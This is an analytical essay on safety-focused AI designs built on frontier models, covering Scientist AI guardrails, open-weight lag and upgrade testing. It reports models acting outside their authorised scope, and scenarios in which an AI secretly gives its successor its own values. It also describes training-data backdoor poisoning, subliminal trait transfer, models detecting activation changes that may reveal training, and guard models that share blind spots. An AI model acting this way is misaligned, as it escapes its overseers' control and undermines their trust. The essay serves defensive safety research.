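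Random errors would probably do less damage than a consistent slant. If the language model tended to record reassuring statements about AI as facts, the posterior P_n would itself assign too much probability to reassuring claims about AI. The theorem wouldn't cover this, because it uses P_n to determine which Predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate manipulation of the data from their analysis, and note that their design doesn't rule out attacks on the software that rewrites the data.

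A builder could limit the language model to attributing claims, which is easy to check because other software can compare each record with the original page. Simple rules can identify facts by their origin, such as a measuring instrument's log or a theorem accepted by proof-checking software. Using models from several developers would expose mistakes that only one model makes, but it would help less with habits that all the models learned from the same internet.

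Frontier models could safely do more outside the Predictor. LawZero describes Scientist AI as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. A flawed generator can leave out a good explanation, but it can't set the probabilities of the others. The scaffold may also call an untrusted agent and have the Predictor check the agent's proposals.

### Whether imitation creates goals

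The ban on pretrained models matters most if Bengio is right that imitating people gives a model their goals. Bengio and colleagues add in a 2025 paper that ordinary human self-preservation or moral weakness might be enough to make such a model dangerous, because it could run many copies of itself that exchange information much faster than people can.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reach a more reassuring conclusion in a 2025 article, *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*. Cohen is also an author of both Scientist AI papers, so the disagreement is probably narrower than it looks from the titles. An existentially safe system, meaning one that won't destroy humanity, can still lie to its users or resist shutdown. Bengio's hypothesis about where such behaviour comes from could be right even if pure imitation never leads to a catastrophe.

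Hubinger and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion as Cohen and Hutter about human text. They expect predicting text written only by people to be fairly safe, even when the people are unusual, and think the serious danger comes from predicting AIs. An argument about imitating people therefore doesn't automatically apply to a new base model, because its training data include a lot of AI-written text.

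Much of the dispute depends on whether the imitated goals would be consistent. Suppose a model with access to a company's computers imitates an employee who has learned that he will lose his job, and it copies confidential files. The company suffers the same loss whether the model has a goal or is only predicting what such an employee would do. But an extinction-scale disaster would require many copies to pursue compatible aims for a long time. Pure imitation of many different people seems unlikely to produce that, since each prompt leads the model to imitate a different person. Post-training, however, pushes the model towards one character, which every copy shares.

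On this view, a base model is a better starting point than a finished agent, and a builder has less reason to reject it than the July paper implies. But the paper sets a higher standard than avoiding extinction. A guardrail must be able to rely on the Predictor's answers, and a model that sometimes imitates a dishonest person fails that standard even if it has no lasting aims. LawZero also cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about bad behaviour become more likely to behave that way.

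### What nobody has tested

The July paper contains no experiments. Its accuracy results hold as data and computing power grow without limit, and they assume that the Predictor will interpret factual statements as intended. That assumption is a particular concern in politics and business, where nearly all the data are claims rather than measurements. The claim that a Predictor would predict text as well as a language model is also untested. The 2025 paper stated that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power. The July paper supports this only if the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, which the paper assumes.

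The theorem addresses the danger of a Predictor with hidden goals, but not the dangers of unintentional errors, deliberate misuse, interactions between Predictors, or agents that people build around a Predictor. The design also doesn't fully solve the problem of extracting a model's knowledge. A Predictor could contain knowledge that it can't express in words, which would make its written explanations incomplete.

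In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers, none of which reported a trained Scientist AI. The page may be incomplete, since it didn't list the July paper either. One of the three tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that they could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations and locate the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so the team suggests that a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. A Predictor that started from such a model might inherit this ability, which would make its good behaviour during training weaker evidence of how it would behave in use.

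LawZero also depends on outside funding. The July paper's acknowledgments list the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, Coefficient Giving and the British research agency ARIA, among others, but the paper gives no budget for a full-sized Predictor. Grants can pay for small versions, which could answer the question about pretrained models fairly directly. A team could train many small Predictors on the same rewritten data, starting half from random parameters and half from a pretrained model, and compare those that reached the same loss. If the pretrained group underestimated harm in a coordinated way much more often, the ban would be worth its cost. If the two groups behaved alike, builders would have some reason to try the cheaper start at a larger scale.

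## Getting each new model and re-testing the design on it

Before using a new frontier model, a builder has to get it in the form the design needs and re-test the design on it. Both steps add to the delay L. Getting the model takes almost no time if the design only sends it queries, but it can take months if the builder has to change the model's parameters or read its internal activations.

### What each kind of access allows

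| What the builder can do | Inside the laboratory | As a paying customer | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change pretraining | Yes | No | No, but they can train the released model further |
| Fine-tune | Yes, by any method | Only in ways the company offers | Yes, within the licence and their budget |
| Read internal activations | Yes | Normally no | Yes |
| Send queries | Yes, even before release | Yes, while the company permits it | Yes, on their own computers |
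| Keep an old version | Yes | While the company still offers it | Indefinitely |

A builder who uses CaMeL can try a commercial model on the day it comes out, though perhaps only in a restricted version. Anyone outside the laboratories who wants to use probes or retraining will usually have to wait for an open-weight model, whose parameters people can download and modify.

### How far open-weight models trail

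In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Both estimates use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, the researchers take the best open-weight model available and count back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

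This method favours open models. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations from resampled benchmark scores. Requiring its central estimate to be higher raises the average lag to six months. The average gap of eight points also suggests a longer lag, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed companies don't always release their strongest models.

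*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against applying either figure to other skills.

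CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in joint testing by the two institutes, Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

Newer estimates fall in a similar range. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The most recent figures are from 3 December, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

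Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had extrapolated the shrinking gap on a single index and projected that it would close that same day, 3 December 2026. He doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. A builder should probably plan for a lag of three to seven months, depending on the task.

If we call this lag G, the equivalent delay of a design built on open weights becomes:

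D = G + L + T · log2(1/r)

Suppose the frontier doubles every four months, the design retains three quarters of its component's capability, and fitting and testing take two months. The design is then 7.7 months behind the frontier with a lag of four months, and 10.7 months behind with a lag of seven. The same design built on the newest closed model is 3.7 months behind. The gap stays constant as long as G does, so the builder still avoids the main problem of a rival paradigm.

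However, open-weight developers could let G grow. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk found developers waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its parameters, with the reasons shifting from safety reviews to commercial ones. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. Licences are changing too. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2, and Alibaba limits commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max.

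### Retraining an open model to catch up

A builder might make up some of the lag by training an open model further. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues at Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London claim that such training can reach frontier performance. They say their starting model, Qwen3.5-397B, was broadly level with the frontier of November 2025. They report that the finished model, Thomson-1.0-Large, surpassed flagship models released as late as June 2026 on a wide range of tasks, a gain of up to seven months.

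Thomson's average over 24 tests was 78.5 per cent, compared with 73.0 for the original Qwen model and 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. But about half of the improvement over Qwen came from two tests: political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, and handling long documents, where it rose from 53.0 to 75.3. Without the neutrality test, Thomson averages 77.7 and Kimi K3 averages 77.6. A builder who didn't need the neutrality training could therefore have done about as well on average by downloading Kimi K3, if they had the hardware to run it and could accept its licence.

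The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both appear elsewhere in the same report. The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 per cent, far below Opus 4.8's 57.4. In a separate blind study comparing Thomson with GPT-5.6 Sol, experts preferred Thomson's answer in 54 per cent of comparisons and Sol's in 33 per cent. However, Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its competitors had ordinary web access. Chen and colleagues describe this as a comparison of whole systems, so it doesn't show that the model itself is better.

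The team has an interest in the result. Thomson Reuters sells services to lawyers and accountants, and Silverman's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* records that the project's leader is both the company's head of AI research and associate director of the joint laboratory. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a well-funded team can bring an open model close to the frontier on the professional tasks it trains the model for. Because the training included reinforcement learning for research with tools, it doesn't help a builder who wants a strictly non-agentic system.

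The final training run was cheap, but the whole programme cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure that the team can reuse. The three months of development don't include any time before the first experiments. A hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B came out on 16 February 2026, and the Thomson report uses prices from August, so more than five months passed between the original model's release and the finished report. Retraining narrows the gap only if it gains more months of frontier progress than it takes, which Thomson may have achieved in law but did not achieve in coding.

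### When a supplier changes its mind

Paying customers get newer models, but their access depends on the supplier. In August 2026, OpenAI told the makers of the programming tool Cursor that it intended to stop supplying them. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, and OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it made the decision because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day of access, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, and refused to supply any future models in the meantime.

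OpenAI was also a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted Cursor in order to compete with other companies' coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. A builder whose safe design becomes popular could likewise have a supplier that sells an unrestricted product to the same customers.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached a new agreement on 2 December, which included its GPT-6 models and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use them. By then, SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The dispute still left the developers without a promise of new OpenAI models for 96 days. Their product would have survived the cutoff because it also offered models from other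 companies, but a design that relied on fine-tuning or special access at OpenAI might not have.

A supplier can also decide not to release a model to anyone. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An outside builder who had planned to upgrade to that model would have had to keep the old one, but would also have avoided using a model with a known fault. Even a released model can become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did when it was suspended after launch.

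Safeguards can also block a legitimate design. @IT reports that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a builder has already downloaded. As AISI points out, the developer can't change or monitor it, and anyone can remove its safeguards. A builder who makes a safe design from such a model therefore leaves the unsafe original in circulation. Access to future open models is less certain. The strongest open models are nearly all Chinese, and in late July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Such a ban could leave an American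 builder with only weaker open models.

### Why old safety results don't carry over

A builder can't assume that a new model behaves like the old one. In simulations by AISI with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra took unrequested actions outside its assigned scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A builder whose limit was 10 per cent of runs would have approved Sol and refused Astra. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, so a builder who relied on reading the model's reasoning would have had to check whether that still worked.

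Retraining a model can change its safety as much as replacing it. Chen and colleagues also tested Snowdon-1.0-Large, a version of Qwen3.5-397B that they retrained to follow a published set of values. The table shows percentage scores on their three safety tests, where higher is better.

| Test | Original Qwen model | Snowdon, values retrained | Thomson, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
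| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Training for better values greatly improved neutrality but made the other two scores much worse. Thomson regained most of the loss but still scored below the original on both. A builder who tested only for the intended improvement would have missed these declines.

Some safety evidence remains valid after an upgrade. CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add a step to the plan comes from the interpreter, so it holds for any planner model. But builders have to collect new evidence that the planner itself writes harmless programs. They can keep the two kinds of evidence apart by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. When the model changes, they mark the claims whose evidence came from the old model's behaviour.

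OpenAI published a post on safety cases for training in September 2026. Such a safety case makes sense for a builder who retrains models, because an agent that can use tools may do harm before anyone decides to release it. That builder needs one safety case before training starts, covering the training environment and its tools, and another before release.

### An upgrade procedure

A builder should choose a fixed set of capability and safety tests before the new model arrives, and run the old and new designs on all of them with the same software and budget. The capability tests should include the new model without the safety measure, so that the builder can measure r again. The safety tests should run with the safeguards off, to measure what the model tends to do, and with them on, to measure how much harm gets through. The builder should keep the tests private so that the answers don't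 end up in training data. The builder can add new tests to the fixed set, but replacing it would make the old and new results impossible to compare.

The builder should also write down the limits for passing before seeing any results, because a large gain in capability makes it tempting to excuse a safety failure. The limits determine how many test runs the builder needs. Suppose a harmful action has a probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To have 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit, a builder who sees no harmful actions needs this many runs:

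| Highest acceptable rate | Runs needed with no harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

These numbers apply only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. One person spending half an hour on each of 299 runs would need about 150 hours to check them all, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. Software can do a first pass, but the builder then has to know how many harmful actions the software misses.

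A design that passes should go to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles 100,000 tasks a day and sends 5 per cent of them to the new design, or 70,000 tasks in two weeks. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about seven times in that period, whereas 299 test runs would have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. The builder needs monitoring that would detect the fault, and should give the new design only tasks where a mistake can be reversed.

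The old model should stay ready throughout the upgrade, along with the prompts, filters and probes that worked with it. If the new design exceeds a limit during the limited release, the software can send all tasks back to the old model. Users of open weights can keep the old model as long as they like. Paying customers need the supplier to keep offering it, ideally under a contract with a notice period longer than an upgrade takes.

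Finally, the builder needs a rule for when to refuse the upgrade. A simple rule is to refuse if any safety result exceeds its limit, however much capability has improved. The rule should also cover repeated attempts. If an unsafe design has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, three independent attempts give it a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once. So a builder who repairs a design after it fails should retest it with some new cases and require a stricter result. The builder should also refuse an upgrade that passes every safety test but completes fewer tasks than the old design, which can happen when the safety measure doesn't suit the new model.

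### What testing adds to the delay

Suppose it takes one week to connect the new model and adjust the prompts and filters, two weeks to run the tests, one week to review the results and decide, and two weeks for the limited release. L is then six weeks, or about 1.4 months. If the tests reveal a fault that the builder can repair, repeating the first three steps adds four weeks.

The table shows where the design stands on the day it replaces the old one for all users. It assumes frontier capability doubles every four months and the design retains three quarters of its component's capability. The last two rows also assume that open models trail the frontier by four months and that any retraining is for safety and doesn't raise capability.

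| Situation | L | Design's horizon as a share of the frontier's | Equivalent delay (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, passes first time | 6 weeks | 0.59 | 3.0 months |
| Closed model, one repair | 10 weeks | 0.50 | 4.0 months |
| Open model, passes first time | 6 weeks | 0.30 | 7.0 months |
| Open model, three months of retraining | 19 weeks | 0.18 | 10.0 months |

Skipping the limited release would raise the share in the first row only from 0.59 to 0.64, which is too small a gain to justify losing the best chance of catching rare faults. Early access would help more, because the builder could run most of the tests before the model comes out. Teams inside a laboratory already have early access, and AISI's tests of Astra show that a supplier can give it to outsiders too. Without it, a builder can save time by automating the tests and preparing the reviewers in advance. But tests will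 take longer as models take on longer tasks, since even a fast agent may need hours for a job that would take a person days.

Refusing an upgrade keeps the old model in use for longer. Suppose a supplier releases a model every twelve weeks, the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and each upgrade takes six weeks. The model in use is then 18 weeks old just before its replacement, and the design's horizon is 0.37 of the frontier's. If the builder refuses one model and accepts the next, the old model reaches 30 weeks and the ratio falls to 0.23. The ratio returns to 0.59 as soon as the next upgrade succeeds, so a single refusal sets the design back only temporarily. If every later model fails too, the design falls another month behind each month.

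A builder can make that less likely by keeping the design compatible with models from at least two suppliers and testing it on each. Running the tests in parallel adds cost but little time. Having a second supplier also gives some protection against a decision by the first. Cursor's 76 days of notice would have been enough to switch to another company's model in six weeks, or in ten weeks with one repair, but not enough for a second repair.

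## Testing for flaws inherited from the frontier model

Tests on a new model measure how often it misbehaves, but they don't show where the misbehaviour came from. A builder needs to know the source to remove a flaw, because faults in the pretraining data and faults in the builder's own retraining need different repairs. A model can acquire a flaw from its pretraining text, from later training on a narrow task, or from data that another model wrote. It can also have abilities that nobody set out to teach it.

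### Text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The training data differed only in its content about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus roughly 1 per cent of synthetic articles, lectures and stories about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

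The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the official values or secretly make it follow the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
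|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it extended to scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the model's choices became less consistent. On the other scenarios, the rate didn't rise. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, but the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion.

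Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, which included safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained with good examples. A builder who starts from a base model can therefore inherit tendencies that ordinary safety training doesn't remove. Oddly, the model pretrained with bad examples ended up better aligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. If so, a builder can't predict a finished model's flaws from the contents of its pretraining data.

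The team pretrained each model only once and didn't use the reinforcement learning on reasoning that frontier developers use. The models were too weak for long tasks with tools, so the test measured which actions they chose in written scenarios. The study also looked at the effect of text about AI, so it is only indirect evidence for Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that models pick up human drives by imitating human text.

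An attacker could also add harmful text to the training data by publishing pages that they expect developers to collect. In these pages, an unusual phrase would always come before a certain kind of harmful output. A model trained on enough of them may acquire a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the phrase does. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. Tice and colleagues leave open whether the same is true for general tendencies such as deception. If it is, the size of a frontier training set offers little protection against such poisoning.

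Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger is one of a million equally likely phrases and each test run contains one of them, 10,000 runs have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. The timing of the poisoned text may matter too. Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents affected their base models more when they were added near the end of training. A builder who continues training a downloaded model should therefore check the data they add especially carefully, and this is also the data they control most.

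### Narrow retraining with broad effects

A builder can create a new flaw while retraining a model for another purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write code with security holes, without warning the user, sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security.

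The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it. This risk especially affects builders of safe systems, because they often train on examples of attacks, deception and dangerous requests. A model that learns to produce such examples for a filter could behave worse in other ways.

Tice and colleagues report that later work found the same problem in realistic post-training. They tested whether pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI would prevent it, and found that it did not. They describe two later methods as the best available defences. Inoculation prompting uses training examples that explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to produce it when nobody asks. Activation steering shifts the numbers inside the model during training.

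To detect the problem, a builder has to test the model on subjects far from the retraining data, both before and after retraining. A builder who retrains a model to refuse questions about explosives, for example, should also check whether it still gives honest financial advice.

### Traits that pass through another model's data

Builders often use a frontier model to write training data for a smaller or safer one. They can filter out harmful content, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

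van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. Software removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000 examples. The team then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these examples. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. Finally, the team asked both students to name their favourite animal.

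The students often picked up the teacher's preference, and the effect was even stronger for politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed this. When the teacher favoured pandas, a simple classifier could barely tell its sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.50.

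The results varied widely. Some animals, including elephants, dogs and tigers in Qwen, became less popular after training on numbers generated by a model that favored them. Continuing chess openings passed on preferences less strongly than continuing number sequences did. Gemma 3 showed a smaller effect than Qwen. Ministral 8B showed almost none, and nobody yet knows why.

### Why a shared origin matters

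Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different parameters, and they gave a mathematical reason to expect it between models that share a starting point. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that training or an instruction has shifted the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ from the student's. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by:

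step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · step = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers and the teacher's change was about owls. If the student had started from different parameters, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the product could be negative. But the argument covers only one small step. It doesn't show how strong the transfer is or rule out transfer between unrelated models.

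Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is possible. They used small base models that differed in known ways, such as their starting parameters or the order of their training data. The table covers students trained on numbers using Pythia, a family of research models. It shows how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was, and the typical rise in that probability among those students.

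| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect between unrelated models is too consistent to be chance. In the last row, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the effect is very small, and the median leaves out the 81 per cent of students that didn't beat the controls. In another family, OLMo, the median fell only from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 for models that differed in both starting parameters and training text, so a different origin reduces the effect more in some families than in others.

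Tang and colleagues found that related pairs no longer had a consistent advantage after on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and trains to match the probabilities the teacher would give each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 unrelated pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher passed on more of it than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

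Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, because a list of probabilities carries much more information than a single chosen word. The extra information also gives a trait more ways to pass into the new model. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison of the two models' probabilities, the transfer dropped sharply, and it almost vanished from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Developers could exclude words in the same way, but only for a trait they already suspect.

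### How fragile the transfer is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect depends on LoRA, a training shortcut that leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, LoRA at rank 8 trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters of Qwen and Gemma models.

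Tang and colleagues found transfer with full training in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is too strong. Even if it occurred only with LoRA, many outside builders couldn't dismiss it, because they use LoRA to save money.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only under the system prompt used in training. At rank 32, a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with its training prompt. It did so in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, close to the 8.9 per cent of a model without the training. A tester who left out the system prompt would have concluded that almost nothing had passed from the teacher.

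Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one proposal, that a model's probabilities for unrelated tokens are linked, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Another is that the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed vector added to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector. The paper also notes that capabilities and backdoors, which matter much more than a preference for owls, can pass from teacher to student in this way.

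Most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences in small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. I expect visible errors in model-written data to do a builder more harm than hidden traits. Still, a builder can check for hidden traits with little effort by training a second student on the same tasks with data from a different, trusted model and comparing the two. Testing for a known trait is also easy. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used 50 free-form questions for each trait, but a builder has to guess what the trait might be before writing such questions.

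This kind of transfer should be weaker in a predictor trained from scratch on data that a language model has rewritten, because the two models do not share an origin. However, Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some transfer could remain.

### An ability that nobody set out to teach

LawZero studied whether models can detect disturbances in their own activations, which is an ability rather than a bad habit. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) extended the study to eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence was affected. The disturbance was either dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero, or random noise. Every model reached at least about 80 per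 cent accuracy, and most reached 100 per cent.

To check whether a disturbance simply draws a model towards the affected sentence, whatever the question, the team asked which sentence was about animals while disturbing one sentence at random. At moderate strengths, the models still answered correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, so they could ignore the disturbance when the question was about something else.

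Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. As the disturbance grew stronger, only two Qwen models became more accurate at identifying both dropout and noise. Most of the others could learn the difference from a few labelled examples in the prompt.

For a builder, the most important result is that the ability is already partly present in the base model, so going back to that model would not remove it entirely. Olmo's developers publish versions from each stage of training. The base model could locate disturbances better than chance, and every later version exceeded 95 per cent. But the base model could only guess when it saw a single sentence and had to say whether anything had disturbed it.

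Dropout is the disturbance that might reveal to a model that it is in training, because developers who use it switch it off afterwards. But the experiment applied dropout to finished models in ordinary use, then asked them about it directly. It didn't test whether a model would notice dropout in a real training run, connect it with training, or behave differently as a result. Developers also train many recent models without dropout. The study is good evidence of an ability that few people had thought to test for, but not of deception.

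### Choosing a guard that makes different mistakes

A builder who can't remove an inherited flaw can add a second model to catch the errors it causes. Another model from the same company is convenient and often very capable, but it may have the same flaw and approve those errors.

Suppose a system makes an error in 1 per cent of tasks, and the builder can choose between three guards. The miss rates in this table are illustrative.

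| Guard | Share of errors it misses | Tasks with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% |
| Strong and independent | 10% | 0.1% |
| Weaker but independent | 30% | 0.3% |
| Same family as the system | 60% | 0.6% |

On these numbers, the weaker independent guard lets through half as many errors as the related one, even if the related one is better at most tasks. Using both would be better still, unless the related guard also misses every error that the independent one misses. If they miss errors independently, only 18 per cent of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.6), which leaves uncaught errors in 0.18 per cent of tasks.

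A guard's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. To measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, researchers start from the agreement that chance would produce. If two unrelated models are each right 90 per cent of the time, they are both right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so they match in 82 per cent. A measure called error consistency compares the observed match, c_obs, with this expected match, c_exp:

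κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two models actually match in 91 per cent of cases, κ is 0.5. For two models with the same error rate e, the share of one model's errors that the other also gets wrong is:

m = e + κ(1 − e)

If e is 10 per cent and κ is 0.5, m is 55 per cent. The second model also gets wrong more than half of the cases the first one gets wrong, although it is right 90 per cent of the time overall.

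Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count different wrong answers as disagreement and account for each model's confidence. They then had nine models judge other models' free-form answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more like themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, with 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41.

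The judges' preference for similar models remained when Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. Judges also gave higher ratings to similar models from other companies, so the effect of similarity was distinct from favouritism towards a model family.

### How different the available models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for similar mistakes on a much larger scale. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

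The share of errors that a guard would miss depends on both this agreement and how often the guard is wrong when the system is. Suppose the guard answers each question itself and raises an alarm whenever its answer differs from the system's. It misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If it is wrong on half of the system's errors and agrees with the system on 60 per cent of those, it misses 30 per cent of errors. If its wrong answers were random, it would miss 17 per cent.

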